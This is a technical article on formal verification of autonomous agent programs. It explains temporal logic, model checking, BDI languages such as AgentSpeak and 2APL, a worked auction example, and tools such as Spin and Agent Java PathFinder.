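# Formal verification of autonomous software agents: what can be proved about agent programs and where proof stops

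## What it means to verify an agent program

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every run its description allows. Engineers apply it to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. An agent program is code that senses an environment, keeps its own state and chooses actions to achieve goals. Researchers have verified such programs for search-and-rescue robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft. Typical requirements are that a satellite always tries to return to its path when it detects that it has left it, or that a bidder in an electronic auction never offers more money than it has.

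### Agents and ordinary programs

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, use a payroll program to show how an ordinary program differs from an agent. The payroll program takes input from the world and produces output, but it runs once and then waits to be called again, and its output would not normally change what it reads next time. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and thereby affects what it senses later. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, as they concede. A spell checker that a writer starts from a menu is typically an ordinary program, but one that monitors the typing and corrects it as the writer works might well be an agent.

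Several features of agent programs complicate verification. A program that runs indefinitely has no final output to compare with a correct answer, so the requirement must describe its behaviour throughout the run. When a program's actions change its later inputs, verification must consider the program and its surroundings together. Those surroundings often contain other agents. In an auction with three bidders, for example, what each bidder should do depends on what the other two do. Computer scientists call a collection of interacting agents a multi-agent system.

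An agent program tends to have more than one plan for reaching a goal and chooses among them without human help. With ordinary software, we care what it does and when. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013) that with an autonomous system, we often need to know why it chose one action over another. A neural network can act autonomously while its reasons stay opaque, so they work with agents whose reasons are explicit in the program.

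The most common design of that kind is belief-desire-intention, or BDI. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing and the plans it has committed to. These terms name parts of a program's memory. Rao and Georgeff (1995) point out in *BDI Agents* that a belief component can be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

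Fisher and colleagues illustrate the design with a plan for getting a meal. If the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. These beliefs may be wrong; for example, the agent may have no money. An interpreter executes such plans by repeating a loop called the reasoning cycle, in which it perceives, chooses a plan and carries out a step.

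Storing intentions saves an agent from working out the best action afresh at every moment. Rao and Georgeff illustrate the need for this with air-traffic management, where the wind can change while the system is still computing a landing sequence. Constant recalculation takes time that the system needs for acting, but a plan that runs to its end without reconsideration may no longer fit the situation. With stored intentions, an agent can keep to a plan and drop it only under certain conditions, which designers can set. Suppose an agent is on its way to a shop to buy food. A blindly committed agent ignores any information that conflicts with the trip. A single-minded agent gives up the trip if it comes to believe that the shop has burnt down. An open-minded agent also gives it up if it no longer desires to eat.

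### System, specification, environment

A proof about an agent program relates a system, a specification and an environment model. The system is the program or a mathematical description of it. The specification is the property to be proved, stated in a formal logic. The environment model describes which events can occur in the outside world and what the agent's actions do. The proof holds only as far as each of these is right.

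A proof that the bidder holding 150 never spends more than 150 may rest on an environment model in which the auctioneer charges exactly the winning bid. If the real auctioneer adds a fee, the bidder can overspend even though the proof is valid. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) warns that designers sometimes cannot describe the environment accurately and in enough detail, particularly in heterogeneous systems, whose components differ in kind.

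Proofs about ordinary software have the same dependence, although its environments are more predictable. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that certain software libraries never crash or misuse memory. Each proof covers the calls that one test program makes to the library, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and assumes that the formal model of the processor and operating system matches the real ones. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs about cryptographic code, but still lists the compiler among the things that must be trusted, along with descriptions of processor instructions copied from the manufacturers' manuals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, points out that the specification can also be at fault, because a checker will accept a proof of a misstated or empty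 theorem even though it establishes nothing.

### Statements about runs

Because an agent runs indefinitely, its specification has to describe its behavior over time. The usual language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of Amir Pnueli's proposal to use temporal logic for programs that run without end. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, which is an infinite sequence of states. LTL's main operators are G ("always", sometimes written as a box) and F ("eventually", sometimes written as a diamond). It also has X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). A system satisfies a formula if all its runs do.

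For the bidder with 150, the formula G(bid ≤ 150) means that its bid never exceeds its money. F sold means that a sale eventually happens, and G(bid → F answered) means that every bid is eventually answered. The operators can be nested, so G F open means that the auction is open infinitely often. LTL cannot express that something merely remains possible, for instance that the auction could always be restarted. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) uses that example to motivate branching-time logics, which distinguish "on all futures" from "on some future". Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), unlike either of these, is made for describing what a group of bidders can enforce against the rest.

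The two basic kinds of specification are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) uses traffic lights to illustrate both. Safety means that the north-south and east-west lights are never green at the same time, and liveness means that a red light eventually turns green.

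Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in the set, so a violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in the set, so it is never too late to satisfy the property. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the auction stays open until a sale" combines "it never closes before a sale" with "a sale eventually happens".

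A finite observation can refute a safety property but never a liveness property. For example, if a traffic light is required to turn green eventually, a driver waiting at red cannot tell whether the light is slow or broken. Adding a deadline ("green within two minutes") turns the requirement into a safety property, because the driver can observe a violation once two minutes have passed.

### Searching for a counterexample

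Model checking is the automatic search of all reachable states of a system for a run that breaks the specification. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Queille and Sifakis in France, proposed it independently in the early 1980s as an alternative to writing proofs by hand. The shopping agent, reduced to five states, is enough to show how it works:

- Home: the agent is hungry and has money. The next state is Empty or Stocked.
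- Empty: it stands before an empty shelf. The next state is Empty again, or Stocked.
- Stocked: it stands before a full shelf. The next state is Bought.
- Bought: it is home with food it has paid for. The next state is Fed.
- Fed: it has eaten, and stays in this state.

The agent's program determines some of these steps and the environment model determines others, such as whether the shelf is full. To check the safety property "always, if the agent has food, it has paid", the checker starts at Home, follows every arrow and examines each state it reaches. It finds five states in total, and the property holds in all of them. If a bug let the agent leave without paying, the checker would reach a sixth state that violates the property and return the path to it.

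Clarke and colleagues describe a method that works backwards to check a liveness property such as "eventually fed". It starts with the set of states where the goal already holds, here just Fed, and keeps adding any state whose arrows all lead into the set. Bought joins first, then Stocked. Empty never joins because it has an arrow back to itself, and Home never joins because it has an arrow to Empty. Since Home is the starting state and is not in the final set, the property fails. The counterexample is the run that goes from Home to Empty and stays there forever.

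LTL checkers usually negate the property and search for a run that satisfies the negation, in this case "never fed" (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, *Model checking agent programming languages*, 2011). An infinite run through finitely many states must revisit one of them, so the checker only needs to look for a path that leads into a loop and avoids Fed throughout.

The programmer can respond to this counterexample by changing the agent so that it tries another shop, or by adding an assumption to the specification. The specification then becomes F stocked → F fed, meaning that if the agent eventually stands before a stocked shelf, it eventually eats. All runs of the five-state system satisfy this, but so does an agent that never leaves home, because it never stands before any shelf. The programmer therefore also has to require F at_shop, meaning that the agent eventually reaches a shop. Such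 empty successes are easy to produce, and the checker reports them as "property holds", the same result it gives for any other success.

Other methods differ in how much they cover and how much effort they take. Testing runs the program on selected cases. It is fast, but it generally cannot guarantee that a property holds in every case. Theorem proving derives the specification from a description of the system through logical steps that a computer checks, and it can handle infinitely many states. In 2011 Dennis and colleagues described it as often very costly because it usually required experts. AI agents have since done such work. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), they built verified programs that check the output of untrusted solvers.

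Runtime verification checks the current run against the specification, not all possible runs. The monitoring code also needs checking, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool for this. The tool relies on a C compiler and on the code users write to respond to alarms.

### State explosion

For LTL, the search time grows linearly with the number of states and exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas tend to be short, so the difficulty comes from the number of states.

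If n agents run side by side and each has k local states, together they can have up to kⁿ joint states, because any state of one may coincide with any state of the others. If each bidder's program has 10 states, three bidders have up to 1,000 joint states, six have up to a million, and twenty have up to 10²⁰. Storing data also multiplies the number of states. If each bidder remembers the highest bid so far, a whole number from 0 to 200, its 10 states become 2,010, and three bidders have up to 2,010³, or about 8 billion, joint states.

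Clarke and colleagues estimate that checkers that store each state separately can handle around a million states. Symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states by compact formulas, has handled systems with more than 10²⁰ states and later more than 10¹²⁰. Those systems were regular enough for the formulas to stay small, so the method may not scale as well to an arbitrary collection of agents. Partial order reduction saves work by not checking every ordering of independent events when the orderings lead to the same result.

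The most general remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out detail and checking a smaller system. A method is sound if it proves only true properties, and complete if it proves all of them. Suppose the shop always restocks an empty shelf by the next step, so that Empty leads only to Stocked and the agent always eats in the end. If we merge Empty and Stocked into one state, At the shop, the step from Empty to Stocked becomes a step from At the shop to itself. The smaller system then has a run in which the agent waits there forever. This counterexample is spurious, since no real run matches it. The method is therefore incomplete, because it can't prove from the smaller system that the agent always eats.

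This kind of abstraction is sound for LTL because the smaller system keeps every run of the larger one, up to differences the formula can't distinguish. The smaller system may also have extra runs, which can violate a property that holds in the original system, so the method is incomplete. Checkers can replay a counterexample on the original system and, if it is spurious, refine the abstraction and try again.

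Soundness in this sense is a property of the method as described. The programs that implement it have bugs, including some that make them accept false results, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* acknowledges. The AI agents in that work built two checkers for each format so that an error in one could show up as a disagreement with the other. This does not catch mistakes that both checkers share.

### What no tool can decide

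No tool could settle every question about every agent program, even with unlimited time and memory. For example, suppose a tool could decide, for any agent, whether it eventually buys food. For any program and input, we could write an agent that first runs the program on that input and then buys food. This agent buys food exactly when the program halts, so the tool could be used to solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program and input whether the computation ever stops. No program can solve that problem, so the tool cannot exist.

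Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved what is now known as Rice's theorem. He stated it for the sets of numbers that programs can generate. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide from a program whether its set has the property. For verification, this means that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions, and verification tools are special methods in this sense.

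Verification tools limit which programs they accept, which properties they check, or how certain their results are. Model checking in its basic form accepts only systems with finitely many states, so an agent that can accumulate beliefs without limit must first be reduced to a finite model. Type checkers, which rule out certain errors by inspecting a program's code, reject some programs that would have run without error. Other tools may return "unknown".

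Bounded model checking searches for counterexamples up to a fixed length. Clarke and colleagues report that it took 69 seconds to find a bug 37 steps long in a circuit with 9,510 memory elements. Any counterexample it finds is a real violation, but if it finds none, a longer one may still exist unless the bound reaches the greatest distance between any two states of the system, which is hard to compute.

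## Agent-oriented programming languages and how they run

In an agent-oriented programming language, the programmer writes an agent's initial beliefs and a set of plans. An interpreter keeps the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions in separate data structures and updates them by fixed rules. A specification can then refer to these structures directly. For example, "the bidder never bids unless it believes it has the money" becomes a statement about the contents of the belief base when the agent bids. In an ordinary program, by contrast, the bidder's budget might be a number that several functions read and change, and the reason for a bid is spread over the calls that led to it.

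Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that older standards for messages between agents define "tell" partly by what the sender believes. If the sender is an old database with a messaging interface, nobody can check whether it complies, because nothing defines when a database believes something. In AgentSpeak, the language they study, an agent believes a statement if it matches an entry in the belief base. Entries also record their sources, so a plan can be usable only if the agent itself saw a drowning person, and not if a passer-by reported one.

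### From PRS to Gwendolen

Most of these languages descend from the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes how PRS was used to control a robot called Flakey. Planning systems of the time usually worked out a whole course of action before taking the first step. Georgeff and Lansky imagined a robot on a space station that has to fetch a wrench but must break off if a warning light shows a jet malfunction. They gave PRS a library of procedures, each with a condition for its use and a body of subgoals. PRS chooses a procedure for a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, so it can use information gathered along the way. The stack of procedures in progress serves as its intentions. In the tests, Flakey planned a route, found its way through corridors, and interrupted its work when a person at a keyboard simulated the malfunction.

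In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) started from object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of modules that exchange messages. He restricted each module's state to components such as beliefs, commitments and capabilities, and the messages to types such as "inform" and "request". He accepted that one can describe anything in these terms, even a light switch that passes current when it "believes" we want it to, but this description isn't useful because we already understand the switch. To justify applying a word like "belief" to part of a machine, he asked for a precise theory of belief, a demonstration that the part obeys the theory, and a use for the theory in analysing or designing the machine.

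Shoham's own language, AGENT-0, is very simple. The programmer writes only the conditions under which the agent makes commitments, for example, that it commits to any action a friend requests. At regular intervals, the interpreter reads new messages, updates beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due. Shoham considered running agents by theorem proving but found it too daunting. He also limited beliefs to single facts and their negations, so that the time needed to check a new fact for contradictions grows at most linearly with the number of beliefs. Because of these simplifications, AGENT-0 agents cannot commit to anything that needs planning, and they believe whatever they are told.

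Anand Rao's AgentSpeak(L) (1996) reduced PRS to a small language based on logic. Rao left out PRS's graph-shaped procedures and its procedures for reasoning about its own reasoning, but kept plans with triggers and conditions, and intentions as stacks of plans. At first the language existed only on paper. In *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* (1998), d'Inverno and Luck built a more detailed formal model and found omissions in Rao's account. Later authors mostly drop the "(L)". Jason, an interpreter written in Java, made AgentSpeak a practical language by adding messages, failure handling and a record of where each belief came from.

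The language 3APL, from the late 1990s, combined logic programming with imperative constructs and had rules that could rewrite a plan while it was running. Dastani (2008) presented a successor, 2APL, in which goals describe states the agent is trying to reach and events report changes it may need to react to. 2APL has separate rules for making plans from goals, responding to events and messages, and repairing failed plans. Dastani reports using it for English and Dutch auctions, among other things.

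GOAL stores no intentions. In each cycle, a rule selects an action and the agent performs it completely, which makes the cycle much simpler. Dennis and Farwer designed Gwendolen (2008) specifically for writing agents that are meant to be verified.

### The auction as a program

The auction can now be written as an AgentSpeak program. The auctioneer sells one item in two rounds of sealed bids. After round 1 it tells each bidder who is behind that it has been outbid, and the highest bid in round 2 buys the item. Here are bidders x and y in Jason's notation, with labels on the left for reference:

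```
Bidder x
     money(100).
     ally(y).
x1   +open(R)    : true      <- !bid(R).
x2   +!bid(R)    : money(M)  <- enter(R); place(R, M).
x3   +outbid(R)  : ally(A)   <- -ally(A); .send(A, achieve, pool(x)).
x4   +outbid(R)  : true      <- leave.
x5   +pledge(K)  : money(M)  <- -money(M); +money(M+K).
```

Bidder y
     money(150).
y1   +open(R)    : true      <- !bid(R).
y2   +!bid(R)    : money(M)  <- enter(R); place(R, M).
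y3   +!pool(A)   : money(M)  <- -money(M); .send(A, tell, pledge(M)).
```

Bidder z has the belief money(200) and the same first two plans as y.

Each plan has a trigger, a context and a body. The trigger is the event that makes the plan worth considering. For example, +open(R) means the agent has come to believe that round R is open, and +!bid(R) means it has adopted the goal of bidding in round R. Capital letters stand for values that the interpreter fills in. The context, after the colon, is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body is a sequence of steps: !g adopts g as a subgoal, ?g looks up g in the belief base, and +b and -b add and remove the belief b. The other steps are actions, such as placing a bid.

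x bids all the money it believes it has. If it is outbid, it can either ask y to pool their money (x3) or leave the auction (x4). If y agrees, it removes the 150 from its own beliefs and pledges it to x, which can then bid 250 and beat z's 200.

### One reasoning cycle

An AgentSpeak interpreter repeats the following steps:

1. It takes in what the sensors report and processes one message from the inbox. Each change in the agent's beliefs creates an event, as does a request to achieve something, if the agent accepts it.
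2. It selects one event.
3. It finds the relevant plans, those whose trigger matches the event.
4. It narrows these to the applicable plans, those whose context follows from the current beliefs.
5. It selects one applicable plan.
6. It makes the plan an intention. A plan for an event from outside starts a new intention, and a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that posted the subgoal.
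7. It selects one intention, executes one step of the plan on top, and clears away any plans that have finished.

If there is no event to handle, or no applicable plan for it, the interpreter goes on to step 7 with the intentions it already has. Here is what x does in round 1 and just after it, leaving out cycles in which x only waits:

| Cycle | Event | Plan selected | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|
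| 1 | +open(1) | x1 | !bid(1) |
| 2 | +!bid(1) | x2, with M = 100 | enter(1) |
| 3 | none | none | place(1, 100) |
| 4 | +outbid(1) | x3, with A = y | -ally(y) |
| 5 | -ally(y) | none is relevant | .send(y, achieve, pool(x)) |

In cycle 1, x executes !bid(1). This changes nothing in the outside world, but it posts an event, and x finds a plan for it in cycle 2. The intention is then a stack with x2 on top of x1. When x2 finishes in cycle 3, the interpreter removes it from the stack and removes !bid(1) from x1, which is then finished too. In cycle 4, both x3 and x4 are applicable, and here the interpreter selects x3.

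Suppose y handles the request before round 2 opens. It removes money(150) from its beliefs in one cycle and sends the pledge in the next. The pledge triggers x5, which replaces money(100) with money(250) over two cycles. When round 2 opens, x bids 250. y no longer has a belief of the form money(M), so its plan y2 is relevant but no longer applicable, and y makes no bid. z bids 200, so x wins.

### The cycle as formal rules

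An operational semantics states each of these steps as a transition between configurations. Vieira and colleagues write a configuration as ⟨ag, C, M, T, s⟩. Here ag is the agent's beliefs and plans, and C is its circumstance, which includes a set of intentions C_I and a set of events C_E. M holds its messages, T holds temporary notes for the current cycle, such as which intention it has selected, and s names the step it has reached. The following rule, slightly simplified in notation, covers what x did in cycle 1:

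```
       selected intention  =  i[head <- !g; h]
  ---------------------------------------------------
  ⟨ag, C, M, T, ExecInt⟩  -->  ⟨ag, C', M, T, ProcMsg⟩

  where  C'_E = C_E ∪ { ⟨+!g, i[head <- !g; h]⟩ }
         C'_I = C_I \ { i[head <- !g; h] }
```

The line above the bar is the condition, and the line below it is the transition that the condition permits. The rule applies when the interpreter is about to execute the selected intention and the next step of its top plan is to achieve g, with further steps h after it and other plans i beneath that plan. The interpreter adds the event "g is now a goal" to the set of events, attaches the whole intention to that event, and removes the intention from the set of intentions. It then starts a new cycle by processing messages. The beliefs, plans and messages do not change.

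The intention has moved from one set to the other, so the agent cannot continue with h until it has found and completed a plan for g. An informal description could easily leave this unclear, but model checking requires it to be specified because it determines which states can follow which.

Vieira and colleagues use twenty such rules for the cycle without communication. That is few for a programming language, and anyone building a verifier can go through them one by one. For clarity, the rules leave out plan failure. When an event has no applicable plan, the rules discard it, but a real interpreter normally starts its failure handling.

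### Choices the rules leave open

The rules refer to three selection functions, for events, applicable plans and intentions, but do not define them. The agent's programmer supplies them or relies on the interpreter's defaults. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) surveys how existing languages handle these choices. Many pick among applicable plans arbitrarily or by their order in the program. The simplest schedulers run intentions first-in, first-out or give each a step in turn.

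Once x is outbid, the outcome depends on which plan the interpreter selects. If it selects x3, x asks y for help and may win. If it selects x4, x leaves and z wins. A proof that "x can end up with the item" therefore holds for the first selection function but not the second, although the program is the same.

Choices between events and intentions are harder to see in the program text. Suppose x's request reaches y just as round 2 opens. In one possible run, y handles +open(2) first and adopts the goal of bidding. In the next cycle it selects y2 with M = 150 and enters the round. It then handles the request by starting a second intention with y3. The first intention is about to place a bid of 150, and the second is about to remove the 150 from y's beliefs. If the interpreter runs the y3 intention first, y gives up its money and then bids 150 anyway. The interpreter checked the context money(M)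 when it selected y2, and nothing makes it check again before the bid.

This run breaks the requirement that a bidder never offers more money than it has. If y's interpreter always runs the oldest intention first, the run cannot occur, because y sends the bid before it sends the money. If y handles the request before it looks for a bidding plan, it makes no bid at all. Testing with one scheduler could therefore miss the fault every time.

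A verifier can handle such choices in two ways. It can fix the selection functions to those of the real interpreter, which keeps the search small but limits the proof to that interpreter and its settings. Or it can explore every selection, so that the proof holds for any scheduler. This takes more computation, since even three intentions of four steps each can interleave in 12!/(4!)³ = 34,650 orders. The search may also report faults that the real scheduler would never produce.

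2APL programmers can remove some choices by marking all or part of a plan as atomic, which makes the interpreter execute it without steps from other plans in between. Making y2 atomic would rule out the faulty run above, but y could still give its money away after placing the bid. To prevent this, y3 should also refuse to pool while a bid is open.

### Goals to do and goals to be

When x finishes the plan x2, the interpreter counts !bid(1) as achieved, even if the auctioneer never received the bid. De Silva and colleagues call this kind of goal procedural, or a "goal to do". A declarative goal, or "goal to be", describes a state, and the agent has reached it only when it believes that the state holds. Jason treats goals as procedural, while GOAL, 2APL and later versions of 3APL treat them as declarative.

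Proving that agent x always completes a procedural goal shows only that some plan for the goal always runs to the end. If the goal is declarative, the proof shows that x comes to believe the result has been achieved, though that belief may be wrong.

2APL builds the declarative reading of goals into the language. An agent does not pursue a goal it already believes to be true, and if a plan ends without achieving its goal, the goal remains and the agent can select another plan. Dastani also points out that a goal can combine several conditions. An agent with the single goal of having five gold pieces and a clean room must achieve both at the same time. With two separate goals, it may collect the gold while the room is dirty and clean the room after spending the gold.

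In Jason, programmers can get much the same effect without changing the language. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* (2006), add a test of the goal to the end of each plan for it. Their example is a robot that has to reach a location. The original plan ends after the action of going there. The revised plan then checks whether the robot believes it is at the location, and fails if it does not. They add one plan that succeeds immediately if the goal already holds, and another that drops the goal if it comes true by other means in the meantime. For x, the revised body of x2 would be:

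```
enter(R); place(R, M); ?accepted(R)
```

The effect of this small change depends on the language. In 2APL, a failed test blocks the plan until the condition becomes true, so x would wait for the auctioneer's confirmation. In Jason, a failed test triggers a search for a plan that could make the condition true, and the bidding plan fails if there is none. If the confirmation usually takes a few cycles to arrive, the test will work in 2APL but fail in Jason unless such a plan exists.

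### Failure and commitment

A plan can also fail because an action fails or because the agent has no applicable plan for a subgoal. A logic program can go back to an earlier choice and try another, since its failed attempt has changed nothing outside the program. An agent may have moved a robot or entered an auction, and it needs further actions to undo that. Hübner and colleagues describe how Jason deals with this. When a plan for a goal g fails, the interpreter suspends the intention and posts the event -!g, for which the programmer can write a clean-up plan. For x it might be:

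```
-!bid(R) : true <- withdraw(R); !bid(R).
```

This plan withdraws x from the round and then tries again, however often the bid has failed. It is a form of the blind commitment that Rao and Georgeff described. If the auctioneer has closed the round and rejects every bid, x enters and withdraws forever. A model checker would find this loop, just as it found the agent that waits forever before an empty shelf.

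To make x single-minded, so that it gives up once it believes the goal is impossible, the programmer can add a plan that reacts to the closing of the round:

```
+closed(R) : true <- .dropGoal(bid(R), false).
```

The value "false" means that x has not achieved the goal, so any plan that needed it fails as well. With "true", the interpreter would treat the goal as achieved and continue with the plan that needed it. These few lines can determine whether a liveness property holds. The property "x eventually bids or gives up" holds only if the program includes the second plan and the environment model notifies x when a round closes.

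Languages such as JACK, a commercial extension of Java, and CAN, a research language, recover from failure automatically. If a plan fails, the interpreter tries another applicable plan for the same goal. If none is left, it looks for an alternative at the goal above. De Silva and colleagues found that the languages differ in when they check whether an alternative is applicable. JACK can check as soon as the goal arises and store the result, whereas CAN checks again after the failure. Suppose y had a backup bidding plan that also required money, but gave its money away while the first plan was running. JACK could still try the backup plan if it had stored it as applicable, whereas CAN would rule it out.

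### Benefits and costs

Suppose y bids 150. Its intention still contains y2 on top of y1, which shows that y bid to achieve !bid(2) and adopted this goal because round 2 had opened. A developer can see these reasons in the stack, and a specification can require them.

The formal rules help only if the interpreter follows them. As of 2020, Jason had several useful features without a formal semantics, including modules and concurrency operators in plans. PRS was in use for about three decades before de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan gave a formal semantics for a fragment of it in 2018. A proof based on a published semantics therefore does not cover an agent that uses features that semantics omits.

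The number of dialects adds to the work of verification. Dennis and colleagues list ten languages based at least partly on the BDI approach, and encoding even one of them by hand for a model checker is tedious and error-prone. The languages share enough structure for them to write common building blocks for interpreters. But differences in how languages handle failed tests or stored alternatives still have to be modelled separately for each language, because they change which runs are possible.

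Adoption has been uneven. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues described industrial uptake as continually growing and pointed to transport, industrial process control and air-traffic control, though much of this was agent technology in general rather than BDI languages. JACK has had the most commercial use of the BDI platforms. PRS has lasted in robotics, where systems based on it have won logistics competitions. Most of the other platforms have stayed largely in universities and research projects. Dastani says he and his colleagues had used 2APL in courses, research and a programming contest, and that a real evaluation would need more sophisticated applications. De Silva and colleagues, who call the BDI model the basis of much research over thirty years, expect assistive agents and long-lived robots to need richer beliefs and better handling of conflicting goals than most current languages offer.

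It is also hard to write plans by hand for a long-lived robot, because the programmer has to foresee the situations it will meet, supply plans for them, and often customise the selection functions. The auction program leaves one such situation uncovered. If y's pledge arrives after x has bid in round 2, x loses to z with 250 in hand, because it has no plan for waiting for an answer or raising its bid. Researchers have added planners that generate new plans at run time, and an agent can also get plans from a language model. Either approach may fill such gaps, but the program text then no longer contains every plan that a verifier would need to check.

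## Model checking an agent's beliefs, goals and actions

If an agent's program contains all its plans, a model checker can in principle explore everything the agent might do with them. Researchers either translate the program into the input language of an existing model checker, or run the program and its interpreter inside a checker that rewinds them to try other continuations. A translated program is faster to check, but the proof then applies to the translation rather than the original. Running the original program avoids this problem, but checking a system of two robots this way can take hours.

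### Translating AgentSpeak for Spin

Spin is a widely used model checker that Bell Laboratories first developed in the 1980s. Its input language, Promela, describes concurrent processes that exchange messages through channels. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes a translator that turns AgentSpeak programs into Promela.

To keep the number of states finite, the translator accepts only a restricted version of the language, AgentSpeak(F), for which the programmer supplies nine limits. These include the maximum number of beliefs, pending events, unread messages and plans in progress. If an agent exceeds a limit during the search, Spin stops with an error, so a limit that is too low can't make a faulty program pass.

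AgentSpeak(F) also excludes some common constructs. Arguments must be constants or plain variables, so bidder x's plan x5 would need rewriting because it adds up x's money with the term M+K. It has no failure handling either, which rules out the clean-up plan that withdraws x from a round and tries again.

The Promela code follows the structure of an AgentSpeak interpreter. Promela has no strings, so each name becomes a number. Channels store the lists of beliefs, percepts, messages, events and intentions. Each plan becomes a procedure with a counter that marks the next step. When a plan reaches a subgoal, its procedure suspends the intention, as AgentSpeak's formal rule requires.

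By default, a translated agent handles events in order of arrival, takes the first applicable plan in the program text and executes one step of each intention in turn. Spin does not explore alternatives to these choices. The translation divides each agent's reasoning cycle into four indivisible parts (checking messages, revising beliefs, handling an event and executing a step). Spin does, however, try every interleaving of these parts across the agents, so the check covers agents that run at different speeds.

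When intentions take turns, Spin never explores the auction run in which y bids money it has already given away, so a proof obtained this way may not hold for another scheduler. Programmers can replace the default scheduler, but they have to write the replacement in Promela, as they do the environment model.

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues built a second translator, from AgentSpeak(F) to Java, for use with the model checker Java PathFinder. Java's data structures can grow as needed, so most of the nine limits become unnecessary, but the programmer must still keep the structures small.

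### Two robots and an outdated belief

The test case has two robots clearing rubbish from a 5-by-5 grid. Robot r1 searches the grid, carries each piece it finds to robot r2, and returns to where it left off. Robot r2 stands at an incinerator and burns the pieces r1 brings. Two pieces of rubbish lie at random positions, and r1's arm may fail up to twice before it grips a piece.

The researchers checked six properties, and five held. The sixth was that whenever r1 believes there is rubbish at its own position, there will eventually be rubbish at r2's position. This can fail even though r1 takes everything it finds to r2. If r1 drops the last piece next to r2, r2 may burn it before r1 updates its beliefs. For a moment r1 still believes there is rubbish where it stands, but no rubbish will ever appear at r2's position again. The robots have worked correctly, and the fault is in the specification,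 which ignores the delay between a change in the world and a change in belief.

The checkers also found ordinary programming errors. In an earlier version, r1's plan for reacting to rubbish had an empty context, so r1 reacted even to pieces it passed while carrying another piece to r2.

### Running the program inside the checker

A translator from AgentSpeak to Promela cannot handle programs written in GOAL or Gwendolen. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a collection of Java classes for building interpreters. It contains data structures for beliefs, plans and intentions, along with ready-made semantic rules. To support a new language, a developer arranges these rules into a reasoning cycle and adds any that are missing. This took about two weeks for GOAL and one week for SAAPL, a small research language. A single check can also cover agents written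 in different languages.

The interpreter runs in Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of Java PathFinder. Java PathFinder is a Java virtual machine, a program that executes compiled Java code. Unlike a normal virtual machine, it saves the states it passes through and returns to them to try other choices, such as running a different agent next. AJPF adds a language for stating properties of agents and code that checks those properties.

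The advantage of AJPF is that it executes the agent program as written, but it does so on an AIL interpreter, and most languages have their own standard interpreter that is faster and more up to date. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013), in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, compare the choice of interpreter to choosing between two C compilers, which should in theory give the same results. Dennis and colleagues had not proved that their GOAL interpreter matches the language's published semantics, though they thought such a proof feasible. This matters less for Gwendolen, which grew out of the design work on the AIL and has an interpreter that uses the AIL.

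The environment also has to be a Java program. To verify an agent that controls a robot, the programmer writes a Java model of the robot's surroundings. If the agents will run on several machines, the programmer has to represent the network between them inside a single program.

### The property language

AJPF's property language is LTL with five additions. Since G now stands for "goal", a box (□) means "always" and a diamond (◇) means "eventually". The full grammar is:

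```
atom ::= P(f) | B(ag, f) | G(ag, f) | I(ag, f) | A(ag, f)
φ, ψ ::= atom | ¬φ | φ ∨ ψ | φ U ψ | φ R ψ
```

Here ag is the name of an agent and f is a simple fact without variables, such as money(150). The five additions have these meanings:

- B(ag, f): f follows from the agent's beliefs.
- G(ag, f): f is one of the agent's goals.
- A(ag, f): the last action that changed the environment was f, and ag performed it.
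- I(ag, f): f is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it.
- P(f): f is a percept that holds in the environment model.

The formula φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ eventually holds and φ holds at every state before that. The formula φ R ψ ("release") means that ψ holds up to and including the first state in which φ holds, or forever if φ never holds. The diamond formula ◇φ abbreviates true U φ, and the box formula □φ abbreviates false R φ. In the auction, B(x, pledge(150)) R ¬A(x, place(2, 250)) means that x does not bid 250 before it has y's pledge.

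The first two cycles of the auction show the difference between G and I. When x executes !bid(1) in cycle 1, it acquires the goal of bidding but has not yet selected a plan for it, so only G(x, bid(1)) is true. In cycle 2 it selects plan x2, and I(x, bid(1)) becomes true as well.

The language can also express the requirement that y never bids money it has given away:

□(A(y, place(2, 150)) → B(y, money(150)))

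This formula is false in the run where y removes its money and then bids. It can also be false if y bids first and removes the money afterwards, because A(y, place(2, 150)) stays true until some agent acts again. But if z places a bid between those two actions, the formula does not detect the problem. To catch every such case, the specification needs a fact that lasts, such as a belief that y's bid is still open.

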